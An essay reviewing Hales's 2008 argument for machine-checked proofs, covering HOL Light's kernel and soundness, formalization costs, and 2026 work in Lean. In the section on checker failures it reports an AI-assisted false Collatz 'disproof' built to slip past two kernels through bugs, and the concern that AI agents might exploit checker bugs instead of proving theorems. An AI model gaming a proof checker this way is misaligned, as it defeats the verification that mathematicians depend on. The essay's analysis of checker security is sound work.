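# Thomas Hales's essay "Formal Proof" (Notices of the AMS, December 2008)

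## Why Hales wanted proofs checked by machine

Thomas Hales's *Formal Proof* (2008) is an essay on checking mathematical proofs by computer. It was the first of four pieces published under the heading *A Special Issue on Formal Proof* in the December 2008 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the society's general magazine. The other three were Georges Gonthier's account of the four-color theorem, John Harrison's *Theory and Practice* (2008) and Freek Wiedijk's guide to getting started with formal proof. The society put all four online in early November.

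Hales, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, came to formal proof through his work on the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In that arrangement, the face-centered cubic packing, the balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It relied heavily on computer calculation, and the referees spent years on it but could not certify it.

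### Error in software and in mathematics

Hales begins with the unreliability of computers, although he goes on to recommend them. He says, without giving a source, that programmers make 1.5 mistakes per line while typing, catch most of them at once, and still leave about one per hundred lines in the released software. The results include a library fine of 40 trillion dollars, after a scanner misread a barcode, and the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket.

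Mathematical proofs should not depend on unstated assumptions, but even the proof of Euclid's first proposition does. The proposition shows how to build an equilateral triangle on a given segment: draw a circle around each end that passes through the other end, and take a point where the circles cross. Euclid's axioms don't guarantee that the circles cross, and in a plane that had only points with rational coordinates, they would not.

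Gaps are harder to find in a long proof than in a two-line argument, and Hales's next example is a very long proof, Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper". It shows, roughly, that higher-dimensional soap bubbles are smooth rather than jagged. Almgren spent over a decade writing it, the preprint ran to 1,728 pages, and it was not published until 2000. Hales asks what would entitle him to cite the theorem in his own research. He could rely on the reputations of the author and the editors, or he could read the proof, which he would count himself lucky to finish in a year.

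Proofs that depend on computer calculation are even harder to check, because the code must be checked as well as the text. One of Hales's examples is the proof that no projective plane of order 10 exists. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line and any two lines meeting exactly once. Clement Lam ruled it out in 1989 with about 2,000 hours of supercomputer time. Hales (2013) recounts in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* that Lam knew how easily programming mistakes occur and declined to call the result a proof.

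### How the *Annals* refereed the Kepler proof

The Kepler proof was both long and dependent on computer code. The outline in *The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, 2022) helps explain why readers could not fully check it. A packing involves infinitely many balls, so the first step reduces the conjecture to a statement about one ball and its near neighbors. Any arrangement of neighbors that might be denser than the stacked oranges yields a planar graph, a diagram of dots joined by lines that do not cross. A program lists every graph that could come from such a counterexample. Other programs then use linear programming (optimization under linear constraints) to show, for each graph, that no real arrangement of balls fits it. The original version involved over 5,000 graphs, some 100,000 linear programs and about a thousand nonlinear inequalities that a computer also had to prove.

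The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, invited Hales's paper on the Kepler conjecture and gave it to twelve referees. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports that Robert MacPherson, one of the journal's editors, told a Royal Society meeting that the editors had hoped to verify the proof completely and so build confidence in computer-assisted work. "We failed," he said. After four years the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, was 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify it. MacPherson borrowed Ian Stewart's comparison of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and the proof of the Kepler conjecture to a telephone directory.

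The editor's letter to Hales, which he quotes in the 2008 essay, said that the referees had checked many local statements, some of which took weeks, and found every one correct. But they would never certify the whole proof, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem." The essay says the proof had 300 pages of text and about 40,000 lines of code, and that the referees, as far as Hales knew, never examined the code carefully. The figure for the code was too low, since *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) counts well over 50,000 lines by Hales alone and another 137,000 in Ferguson's separate programs, though with a great deal of copying in Ferguson's. The referees gave only "a passing glance" to the program that listed the graphs, which had more than 2,000 lines.

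The *Annals* responded by changing its policy. Referees would still check the human part of such proofs in the traditional way. For the computer part, they would examine how the authors had guarded against error, without necessarily reading the code line by line. The journal published an abridged proof in 2005, and the detailed version appeared a year later in *Discrete & Computational Geometry*.

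Hales was not satisfied with "local checks". A spot check gives good evidence that a proof's steps are typically right, but it can easily miss a single false step that invalidates the whole proof. If one of the thousand inequalities had been false, a referee who tested a hundred of them at random would have missed it nine times out of ten.

Later findings partly support Hales. Hales and colleagues found that the published proof contained an incomplete argument about whether certain regions could be treated as simple polygons, and they needed some thirteen pages to complete it. Hales discovered this gap while rewriting the proof in greater detail to prepare it for machine checking, not through the checking itself. Most of the other corrections were minor. The referees had barely looked at the program that produced the list of graphs, but the list was complete, though it contained duplicates.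 *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the collaborators had corrected hundreds of small errors by the time Flyspeck, the project to check the whole proof by computer, finished in 2014. The theorem held, and the referees' 99% certainty was reasonable, although the proof they reviewed had a real gap.

### Formal proof, and Bourbaki's objection

Hales wanted formal proof in place of local checks. In a formal proof, a checker has traced every logical step back to the axioms, however obvious the step, without appealing to intuition. Harrison adds that people write such proofs in an artificial language with a fixed set of allowed steps, so checking them is purely mechanical. For anything beyond trivial theorems, there are too many steps to do this by hand. A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The user describes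 the proof at a fairly high level, and the program works out the individual inferences.

This is a different thing from a proof that uses a computer to calculate. Hales illustrates the distinction with 1 + 1 = 2. A calculator displays the answer. A formal proof starts from definitions, with 1 as the successor S(0) of zero and 2 as S(1), and derives

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2

from the rules for addition. The original Kepler proof used computers in the calculator's way, and formal proof was meant to put the calculations themselves on the second footing.

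Ordinary proofs are far less explicit than this. A mathematician may show that a graph is planar by drawing it. To formalize that step, someone has to replace the drawing with a written argument that covers every case, then turn the argument into a script for the proof assistant. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians, set out to rebuild mathematics from set theory, but in their *Theory of Sets* they called writing mathematics out formally in full "absolutely unrealizable". That was reasonable for their own system, in which the logician Adrian Mathias calculated that the number 1 takes more than 4 trillion primitive symbols to write.

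Hales blames the design of such systems. They introduce abbreviations and other shortcuts early on, but only as remarks about the formal language, not as part of it. A strictly formal text therefore cannot use the shortcuts, and its length grows enormously. HOL Light, the proof assistant that Hales describes in most detail, allows definitions within the system itself, so a user can name the number 1 once and use the name from then on. The two designs reflect a disagreement about what foundations are for. In Hales's account, Bourbaki treated them as museum pieces, to be looked at but not used. Hales sided with those who regard foundations as unfinished until somebody has used them to write out real mathematics in full.

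### What people had formalized by 2008

The evidence that this was possible is a table of twelve formal proofs, dated 1986 to 2008. Five of them give the range:

| Year | Theorem | In plain words | Proof assistant | Formalized by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Gödel's first incompleteness theorem | A consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided | Boyer-Moore | Shankar |
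| 2004 | Four-color theorem | Four colors are enough for any map | Coq | Gonthier |
| 2004 | Prime number theorem | About n/log n primes lie below n | Isabelle | Avigad and others |
| 2005 | Jordan curve theorem | A closed curve cuts the plane in two | HOL Light | Hales |
| 2006 | Flyspeck I | The list of graphs in the Kepler proof is complete | Isabelle | Bauer and Nipkow |

The choice of system varied partly by country, with HOL used in Britain, Mizar in Poland, Coq in France, and Isabelle in Germany and Britain. Lean, the proof assistant that most mathematicians use in 2026, did not exist in 2008.

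Most of the twelve are textbook theorems that nobody doubted, so the table shows that formalization was feasible but is much weaker evidence that it was needed. Only the four-color theorem and Flyspeck I come from the class of proofs that worried Hales. Very long proofs were formalized later. In 2008 Hales mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem as a leading challenge for the field, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) includes it in a list of formalized theorems. In October 2026 the company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, as Alonso (2026) noted in *Weekly reads*. Its proof is the longest in mathematics, at over ten thousand pages.

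To show what a formal statement looks like, Hales printed the Jordan curve theorem in the form that the computer reads:

```
∀C. simple_closed_curve top2 C ⇒
  (∃A B. top2 A ∧ top2 B ∧
         connected top2 A ∧ connected top2 B ∧
         A ≠ ∅ ∧ B ≠ ∅ ∧
         A ∩ B = ∅ ∧ A ∩ C = ∅ ∧ B ∩ C = ∅ ∧
         A ∪ B ∪ C = euclid 2)
```

The first line applies the theorem to every simple closed curve C (a loop that does not cross itself) in the plane with its usual topology, `top2`. For each such curve, there exist two nonempty sets, A and B, that are open and connected. Open, written `top2 A` and `top2 B`, means that neither set includes any of its own edge, and connected means that each is in one piece. The next line is the condition that no two of A, B and C overlap, and the last is the condition that together they make up the whole plane, `euclid 2`.

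So the curve divides the plane into exactly two pieces. The statement omits the fact, often taught as part of the theorem, that one piece is bounded and the other is not. A reader has to notice such omissions unaided, because a proof assistant checks only the proof of the statement it is given. The terms `connected` and `simple_closed_curve` also mean only what they are defined to mean, and a full specification would list their definitions down to the primitives. Experts still make mistakes in formal statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote the main theorems of fifty papers in Lean for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* and reviewed them by hand, but a later AI audit found mistakes in eleven.

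### Does the argument reach ordinary papers?

The troubling cases Hales cites are all extreme. Most papers contain no code and run to a few dozen pages, so the failure of refereeing on the Kepler proof is weak evidence about them. Hales asserted that the best proof assistants have error rates orders of magnitude below those of the most prestigious journals. On the journals' side, his support was that formalization starts from an ordinary proof and then does strictly more checking. That is a good reason to expect fewer errors, but we can't infer from it how many fewer, and the essay has no count of errors in journals.

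Better evidence exists now, and it is mixed. Serious mistakes occur in papers of ordinary size. Jeremy Avigad, in *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023), cites Sébastien Gouëzel's attempt to formalize a result of Vladimir Shchur in geometry, which uncovered an error that took real work to repair. But Browning and colleagues studied fifty theorems published in the *Annals* since 2020 and found only ten slips in the published statements, spread over nine papers, and essentially all were trivial. For example, one statement omitted the condition n ≥ 3, though the theorem was false for n = 2, and another omitted the condition that a set be nonempty. By October 2, 2026, outside groups using AI had submitted accepted formal proofs of forty of the fifty theorems. The sample leans toward theorems that are easy to state in Lean, and a formal proof need not follow the published argument. Even so,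 these results give little reason to think that the *Annals* often prints false theorems.

Preprints seem to be worse. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reported on an AI search for counterexamples in 656 papers posted before August 2026. About 6% had an error that forced a central claim to be reworked, and another 30% had one that was simple to fix. These papers had not necessarily been refereed, so the figures measure the errors referees need to catch, not the ones they miss.

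Mathematicians have always tolerated small errors, and in 2008 few would have formalized an ordinary paper if those were the only errors left in it. Formalization now takes less work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to formalize their own paper. The number of papers has also become a new strain on referees. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error. For ordinary papers, easier formalization and the strain on referees make a stronger case for machine checking than the one Hales made in 2008. Even so, thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 recommended formal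 proof as a supplement to existing practice, not a replacement for referees (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

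## How HOL Light checks a proof and how far it can be trusted

Machine checking improves on refereeing only if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the referees. To judge whether it does, Hales examines HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant, which he chose for its simple design and because it was the system he understood best. HOL Light is both a logic for doing mathematics and a program that implements that logic, so a flaw in either could produce a false theorem.

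### Types, terms and theorems

Mathematics usually rests on ZFC (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), in which every object is a set, so some absurd questions are legitimate. N. G. de Bruijn, who in 1968 designed the first program for checking general mathematical proofs, gave the example of asking whether the union of the cosine function and the number e contains a finite geometry. HOL Light blocks such questions by giving every object a type. The number e has the type of real numbers, and cosine has the type of functions from reals to reals. A union needs two arguments of the same type, so the program rejects the question as ill-formed.

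HOL Light starts with only two types, `bool` for truth values and `ind`, which is infinite. For any types A and B, there is a type A → B of functions from A to B. Users can build further types, such as the integers and the reals, from nonempty subsets of existing types.

A term is an expression for an object. It can be a variable, a constant, a function applied to an argument, or an expression λx. t, which stands for the function that takes x to t. HOL Light starts with only two constants, equality and a choice operator, ε. A function of two arguments takes them one at a time, so `(=) a` is the function that tests whether something equals a. The expression a = b is short for `(=) a b`.

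A theorem has the form {p₁, …, pₖ} ⊢ q, where the conclusion q follows from the assumptions p₁, …, pₖ. Ten rules of inference produce new theorems. The table leaves out any further assumptions, which the rules carry over to the new theorem.

| Rule | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | a term a | ⊢ a = a |
| Transitivity | ⊢ a = b and ⊢ b = c | ⊢ a = c |
| Equal functions applied to equals are equal | ⊢ f = g and ⊢ a = b | ⊢ f a = g b |
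| Abstraction | ⊢ a = b | ⊢ (λx. a) = (λx. b) |
| Application | the term (λx. a) x | ⊢ (λx. a) x = a |
| Assumption | a term p of type `bool` | p ⊢ p |
| Modus ponens for equality | ⊢ p = q and ⊢ p | ⊢ q |
| Equivalence | q ⊢ p and p ⊢ q | ⊢ p = q |
| Substitution of terms | a theorem with variables | the theorem with terms in their place |
| Substitution of types | a theorem with type variables | the theorem with types in their place |

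HOL Light has three axioms. The axiom of extensionality is that a function is determined entirely by its values. The axiom of infinity is that some function from `ind` to `ind` is one-to-one but not onto, so `ind` must be infinite. The axiom of choice is that if anything has a property P, then the object ε P has it.

The list has no "and", "or", "not", "implies" or "for all". HOL Light defines them later in terms of equality. For example, "p and q" means that (λf. f p q) = (λf. f T T), where T is "true". In other words, every function f gives the same result for the pair p, q as for the pair T, T.

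### A derivation from the rules

Even the fact that equality works in both directions needs a proof. Suppose that ⊢ a = b is already a theorem. Three of the ten rules are enough to reach ⊢ b = a:

1. ⊢ (=) = (=), by reflexivity, with the equality symbol itself as the term.
2. ⊢ (=) a = (=) b, by applying the equal functions of step 1 to the equals a and b.
3. ⊢ a = a, by reflexivity.
4. ⊢ (a = a) = (b = a), by applying the equal functions of step 2 to the equals of step 3.
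5. ⊢ b = a, by modus ponens for equality from steps 4 and 3.

Step 4 equates the statements "a equals a" and "b equals a". Since the first is a theorem, the second must be one too.

We can prove T in the same way. Hales defines it as the statement that equality equals itself. Every definition becomes a theorem, so this one gives ⊢ T = ((=) = (=)). Reversing it by the five steps above gives ⊢ ((=) = (=)) = T. Reflexivity gives ⊢ (=) = (=), and modus ponens for equality then gives ⊢ T.

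In practice, HOL Light users rely on procedures to write out the individual inferences in a proof. To prove that 2682440⁴ + 15365639⁴ + 18796760⁴ = 20615673⁴, for example, a user gives the equation to a procedure that generates all of them. Other procedures simplify polynomials or search for missing steps, and any user can add more.

These procedures could contain mistakes, but they can't create a theorem on their own. HOL Light is written in OCaml, a dialect of ML, which Robin Milner designed for building proof assistants. In Milner's scheme, theorems are a special data type that only the kernel's functions can construct. The function for transitivity, for instance, takes two theorems and returns a third. OCaml's type checker rejects code that tries to turn an unproved formula into a theorem. A faulty procedure may therefore fail or prove something its author didn't intend, but it can't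 make a false statement into a theorem unless there is a fault in OCaml or in the kernel, which has fewer than 500 lines of code.

### The logic and the bug record

The logic is the easier half to defend, because HOL Light's axioms and rules are consistent if those of ZFC are. Hales sketches the argument in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014). He interprets `bool` as a set with two elements, `ind` as a countably infinite set, and A → B as the set of all functions from A to B. Under this interpretation, the three axioms are true and each rule leads from true statements to true statements, so every theorem is true. HOL Light defines FALSE as the statement that every proposition holds, which is false under this interpretation and so can't be a theorem.

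Most mathematicians already accept ZFC, so this assumption adds nothing to what they already believe. Lean needs a stronger assumption. Its logic is consistent if and only if ZFC remains consistent with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" added, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) refines this known result.

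The program is the harder part to trust. Hales puts ordinary software at one bug per hundred lines, which would mean five in a 500-line kernel. At the rate he gives for the most reliable software ever written, such as the space shuttle's, the kernel would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of containing any. A single bug could be fatal, because if it let someone prove one contradiction, they could prove every statement. Hales expected the kernel to be reliable because it is short and readable, eminent logicians had studied it, and it had already checked hundreds of thousands of lines of proof.

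Hales also cited the record of other leading proof assistants, in each of which about three to five bugs had been found over 15 to 20 years. He knew of only one proof retracted because of a bug in a theorem prover, and it came from REVEAL, a system he did not rank among the best. In 1995 a memory error in REVEAL led to a false claim that the program had proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem about the axioms of Boolean algebra. Another program proved the conjecture a year later.

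That last detail weakens the evidence somewhat. Some invalid proofs of true theorems may have gone unnoticed, since a true theorem has no counterexample to reveal the error. The bug counts also include only the bugs that people found, at a time when few were looking hard.

### Proving the checker sound

A more direct approach is to prove that the checker is correct. Hales concedes that this starts a regress, since something has to check that proof too, but he calls it "a rather manageable regress" because the kernel is so small. Harrison tried this inside HOL Light itself, and *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes two obstacles. Tarski showed that a sufficiently strong logic can't define truth for its own statements, and Gödel showed that such a logic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

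Harrison gave two soundness proofs, each for a system weaker than the one used to prove it. In the first, he removed the axiom of infinity from HOL Light and used the full system to prove the weakened version sound. In the second, he added an axiom to HOL Light that provides a type large enough to hold a model of every type the ordinary system can build, then used the stronger system to prove the ordinary one sound. Both proofs have limits, since the first leaves out the axiom of infinity and the second relies on an axiom that HOL Light does not have.

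The proofs covered the kernel's code as well as its logic, but only through what Harrison calls an "imperfect but quite detailed" model of the core, which left out the mechanisms for making definitions. The model also missed loopholes in OCaml. One feature lets a programmer defeat the type system, and another let a programmer edit a theorem after the kernel had approved it. Later researchers closed these gaps using CakeML, a dialect of ML with a mathematically exact definition. Their work led to Candle, a clone of HOL Light that they have verified down to the machine code, as *Candle* (2025) describes.

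A proof of HOL Light's soundness in HOL Light is also suspect, because an unsound program could prove itself sound. In 2008 Hales hoped that researchers would soon translate Harrison's proof automatically so that another proof assistant could check it. By 2014 two other systems, HOL Zero and HOL4, had rechecked a proof of the kernel's correctness in this way, according to Hales's survey of that year. Both use the same higher-order logic as HOL Light, so their agreement is good evidence that the program is correct but adds little evidence that the logic is sound.

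### When two checkers fail together

Exporting any proof to other systems for checking can reduce the risk of accepting a bad one, and Hales estimated by how much. If each system wrongly accepts a bad proof with probability p, and the failures are nearly independent, then n systems all accept it with probability of about pⁿ. For two systems with p = 0.001, that is about one in a million.

The estimate depends heavily on independence. Suppose the second system fails on a tenth of the bad proofs that get past the first, perhaps because its programmers copied some code or misread the same rule. The joint failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. If somebody is deliberately looking for a bad proof that both systems accept, the risk depends mostly on whether such a proof exists and how hard it is to find, so p is not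 much of a guide.

Each of these problems occurred in Lean in July 2026. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1 from any starting number. The disproof was false, but Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the failure to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The proof was built to get past both checkers. Once Kiran Gopinathan had reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

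The nanoda bug was already public, and nanoda's developers had fixed it the week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code, so those two failures weren't independent.

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers had repaired another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes. That is more in a few weeks than the three to five bugs Hales reported for a period of 15 to 20 years. Lean is a different system and was searched far more intensely, but we can no longer use his figure to estimate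 how many bugs a determined search would find.

### Smaller kernels or more checkers?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, blamed the design of systems like Lean, which build recursion and complex data types into the kernel, where any mistake can make the system unsound. The HOL systems derive the same features outside the kernel, from a few axioms. This takes much more work, but a mistake there can't produce a contradiction. Paulson also doubted the value of storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He recommended HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle to people whose main concern is soundness.

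Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued instead that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep every checker up to date. Nanoda caught all the bugs that Selsam's search uncovered, which supports de Moura's view. Those bugs are also a partial answer to Paulson, although they came from a deliberate search rather than from a false proof that someone had mistaken for a real one.

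Lean's own history supports Paulson's view on kernel size. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its entire release history. The Lean 4 kernel gained several features for speed, which introduced some soundness bugs. The Collatz bug was in the code for one of those features. Carneiro proposes combining testing, independent checkers and formal verification, because soundness bugs tend to occur where no developer thought to test.

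### Kernels proved consistent

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) gives two reasons why verification had become urgent by the summer of 2026. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a difficult proof. Joachim Breitner, a developer at the organization that maintains Lean, had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Even so, Lean's manual now classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious.

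In October Lean began to ship with two verified kernels (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's Claude wrote the first, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof resembles the one for HOL Light's logic but also covers the program. It shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory and therefore contains no contradiction. The kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds, with roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In November mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

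The guarantee assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through, much as with HOL Light's proof about itself. The proof also does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or the runtime, the supporting code that handles memory and large numbers. In April 2026 the blog post *log who watches the watchers* described a memory overflow in the part of Lean's runtime that reads files, the same general kind of error that had undone REVEAL.

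To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing a second kernel called con-ron, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way to let a false proof past both kernels. Hales's pⁿ argument applies here to compilers and runtimes, whose failures are more plausibly independent. Candle goes further in guarding against compiler bugs, since its proof extends to the machine code.

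None of these proofs covers the hardware. Stray particles can flip bits in a computer's memory, and Hales noted that this happens more often at higher altitudes. A kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

Hales wrote in 2008 that with any physical device, "it is never a matter of achieving philosophical certainty." He compared confidence in a formal proof to confidence in the measured value of Planck's constant, and he expected technology to push the chance of a false certification down to 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹² and beyond. The comparison suits accidental errors, which become rarer as people add checkers and run them on different machines. But nobody is trying to trick physicists about Planck's constant, so it suits deliberate errors less well. A long record of checking honest proofs is weak evidence that a checker can withstand a deliberate search for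 flaws, while a consistency proof applies to every input, including those designed to fool the checker.

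## What formalization costs and how much can be automated

According to Hales, the standard benchmark in 2008 for formalizing a printed page of textbook mathematics was one week of human labor, or US$150 "at an outsourced wage". He imagined a project to formalize 100,000 pages of core mathematics, perhaps as a giant wiki, and called it "the sequencing of a mathematical genome."

The essay gives no totals, but they follow from its estimates. At $150 a page, 100,000 pages would cost $15 million. At a week a page and 50 working weeks a year, they would take 2,000 work-years. Together, these totals imply pay of $7,500 a year, or $3.75 an hour for a 40-hour week, which was below the US minimum wage at the time. The work-year total is more plausible than the dollar total, because the workers would have to understand the mathematics well enough to supply every step that the textbook leaves out.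 If each of them cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $200 million.

### The QED project and the de Bruijn factor

*The QED Manifesto* (1994), an anonymous pamphlet, had already proposed such a library, a computer system that would hold all important mathematical knowledge, strictly formalized. Hales saw his own Flyspeck project as a very small part of that larger one.

Freek Wiedijk, who wrote one of the companion essays, had already priced a more modest library. Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, covered only the undergraduate curriculum, which he divided into 12 subjects with a 400-page textbook for each. He assumed 3 kilobytes of text per page, a formal version four times as long, and 2.5 work-years for each megabyte of formal text:

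12 × 400 × 3 × 4 × 2.5/1024 ≈ 140 work-years

That is about a week and a half per page, reasonably close to Hales's benchmark. At the same rate, Hales's 100,000 pages would take about 2,900 work-years. But some pages take much longer than the average. A textbook may give the Jordan curve theorem only a few lines, but users of the Mizar proof assistant had spent around four work-years on it and still hadn't finished when Wiedijk wrote.

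The multiplier of four in this calculation is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof it transcribes. De Bruijn had guessed 10 or 20 for his program Automath, and thought the ratio stayed constant throughout a book. Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* measured it on three texts by comparing file sizes. It also compared the files after compression, because trivial differences in notation affect the raw sizes. For instance, the typesetting code for "if and only if" takes 15 characters, while a proof assistant may write `<=>`.

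| Ordinary text | Proof assistant | Factor, uncompressed | Factor, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's book on the foundations of arithmetic | Automath | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Part of a computer science paper on finite topology | Mizar | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices | Mizar | 6.7 | 4.1 |

The factors agree at around four partly because of which texts people choose to formalize. Wiedijk's online list of measurements, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, includes a page of number theory with a factor of 0.44 and a page of topology with a factor of 8.8. Wiedijk remarks there that people seem to choose texts that suit their system, which brings the factor to around four.

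The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to the work it takes. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2025) described formalizing the theorems of four of his own papers. Two of the formal proofs ran to 2,150 and 9,951 lines, yet he spent only a few weeks on each paper, and he calls such line counts "terribly misleading". For two other papers, he estimated that just adding the missing background to a proof assistant's library would take a few months each. The work needed to formalize a page therefore depends heavily on what other people have already formalized.

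This is why a shared library matters so much. Wiedijk's 2007 paper *The QED manifesto revisited* complained that existing libraries either had many contributors or were well organized, but never both. It attributed QED's failure mainly to a shortage of people. Formalizing a theorem was hard work, and the resulting files resembled computer code and had no further use. Lean's library, Mathlib, has since solved much of the organizational problem. In October 2026 Hales said it had over 700 contributors, nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines.

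### Flyspeck's twenty work-years

In 2008 Hales also estimated that his own project, Flyspeck, might take as many as twenty work-years. It finished in 2014, after an estimated twenty work-years. The proof scripts came to about half a million lines, or roughly 25,000 lines per work-year and 100 per working day.

The textbook benchmark of one week per page would have given a much lower figure, six work-years for the proof's 300 pages of text. Hales's retrospective on the project helps explain the difference, as much of the extra effort went into work other than transcription.

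Much of the work was mathematics. Each week Hales asked himself whether to revise the proof or formalize the existing version, and until shortly before the end, revision was always the better choice. The 1998 proof divided space into complicated regions around each ball. When he described these in enough detail for a computer, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way to divide space. It required more cases and longer calculations but made the text much shorter, so Hales rebuilt the proof around it.

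People writing the scripts spent much of their time searching for theorem names. HOL Light users have to cite almost every earlier theorem by name, and Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. He also had to keep the written proof consistent with the formal one as both changed, so he gave each lemma a random seven-letter code that appeared in both.

The original computer programs caused other problems. Hales had written the one that generated planar graphs years earlier, without planning to verify it. He ended up verifying a HOL Light translation of an Isabelle translation of an ML translation of a Java program, which he calls "a very unpleasant experience". Proving the thousand or so inequalities was the largest computing task. An ordinary program could prove them in about 10 hours. HOL Light carries out arithmetic as a series of logical inferences, so it needed about 5,000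 processor hours, even after Alexey Solovyev had made the calculation far more efficient.

The finished proof still depends on one translation done by hand. Isabelle checked the list of graphs and HOL Light checked the rest, so the collaborators translated the statement about the list into HOL Light, where it is assumed without proof. Hales considers this the weakest link in the project.

### What computers could prove alone in 2008

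Hales's best example of a fully automatic proof was the Robbins conjecture, which William McCune's program EQN proved in 1996. The conjecture concerns a set with two operations. One combines elements a and b into ab, where order and grouping make no difference, and the other turns a into [a]. Suppose that for all a and b,

[[ab][a[b]]] = a.

If ab means "a or b" and [a] means "not a", this is a correct law of logic. The conjecture is that the converse also holds, so that any operations with this property obey all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". By then mathematicians had reduced the question to whether there must be elements c and d with [cd] = [c]. McCune's program ran for eight days and found that, for any x, one can take

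u = [x[x]], c = xxxu, d = xu.

In ordinary logic u is "false", so c and d both reduce to x and the equation is obvious. The hard part was deriving it from the single identity above without assuming the other laws of logic.

Hales called this a qualified success. The program was not designed for the problem and solved it without human help, but the problem was well suited to a computer search, and few results like it had followed. Apart from specialized algorithms, automatic provers were at the level of undergraduate homework and "not ready to take on the Riemann hypothesis." They could show, for example, that e is irrational, or that a group is commutative if every element is its own inverse. In practice, people used them to fill in small steps of longer proofs.

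Hales was also wary of programs that seemed to make discoveries. Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician), from a 1976 Stanford thesis, arrived at prime numbers and the fact that every whole number factors into primes in only one way. Hales compared it to a hypothetical program that starts from the axioms for a finite commutative group and deletes conditions. That program would immediately "discover" infinite groups and noncommutative groups, but only because the programmer had chosen a starting point that led straight to them. He was more hopeful about programs that propose conjectures, which had already produced over a thousand conjectures in graph theory.

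For formalization, he hoped that better understanding would one day cut the time for a page from a week to a matter of hours.

### From a week to hours

In an October 2026 guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, Hales called autoformalization, in which AI reads an ordinary proof and writes the formal one, "a practical reality". He wrote that the change happened within about a year. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever the system got stuck.

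The cheapest project on his list was the work of one person. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) set an AI model to formalize the 241 pages of general topology in James Munkres's textbook. The model edited a file, ran a proof checker called Megalodon, and corrected whatever the checker rejected. Whenever the model stopped, a script sent it the same short instruction to carry on, an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 times in all. In two weeks it wrote about 130,000 lines, for about $100 in subscription fees. If those lines covered at least half of the pages, the model's work cost less than a dollar a page, compared with Hales's $150. Megalodon is little known, so the model probably hadn't seen many examples of its language.

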